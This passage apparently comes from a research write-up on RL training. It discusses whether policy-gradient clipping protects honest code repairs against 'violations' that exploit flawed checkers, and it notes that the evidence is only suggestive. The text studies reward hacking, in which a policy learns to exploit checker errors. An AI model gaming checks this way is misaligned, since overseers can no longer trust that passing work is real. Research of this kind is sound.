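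On hard problems, honest repairs may have no lead over violations for clipping to protect, and a violation learned there can spread to problems where honest repairs were ahead. Clipping might also slow honest learning, because it doesn't separate honest behavior from violations any better than the reward does. All of this evidence comes from changing how common each behavior was at the start, not how fast it could grow, so the claim that clipping can turn a small honest lead into a lasting one is still only an argument. *Checking the Checkers* points out that there is a theory for random errors but not yet a similar one for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.
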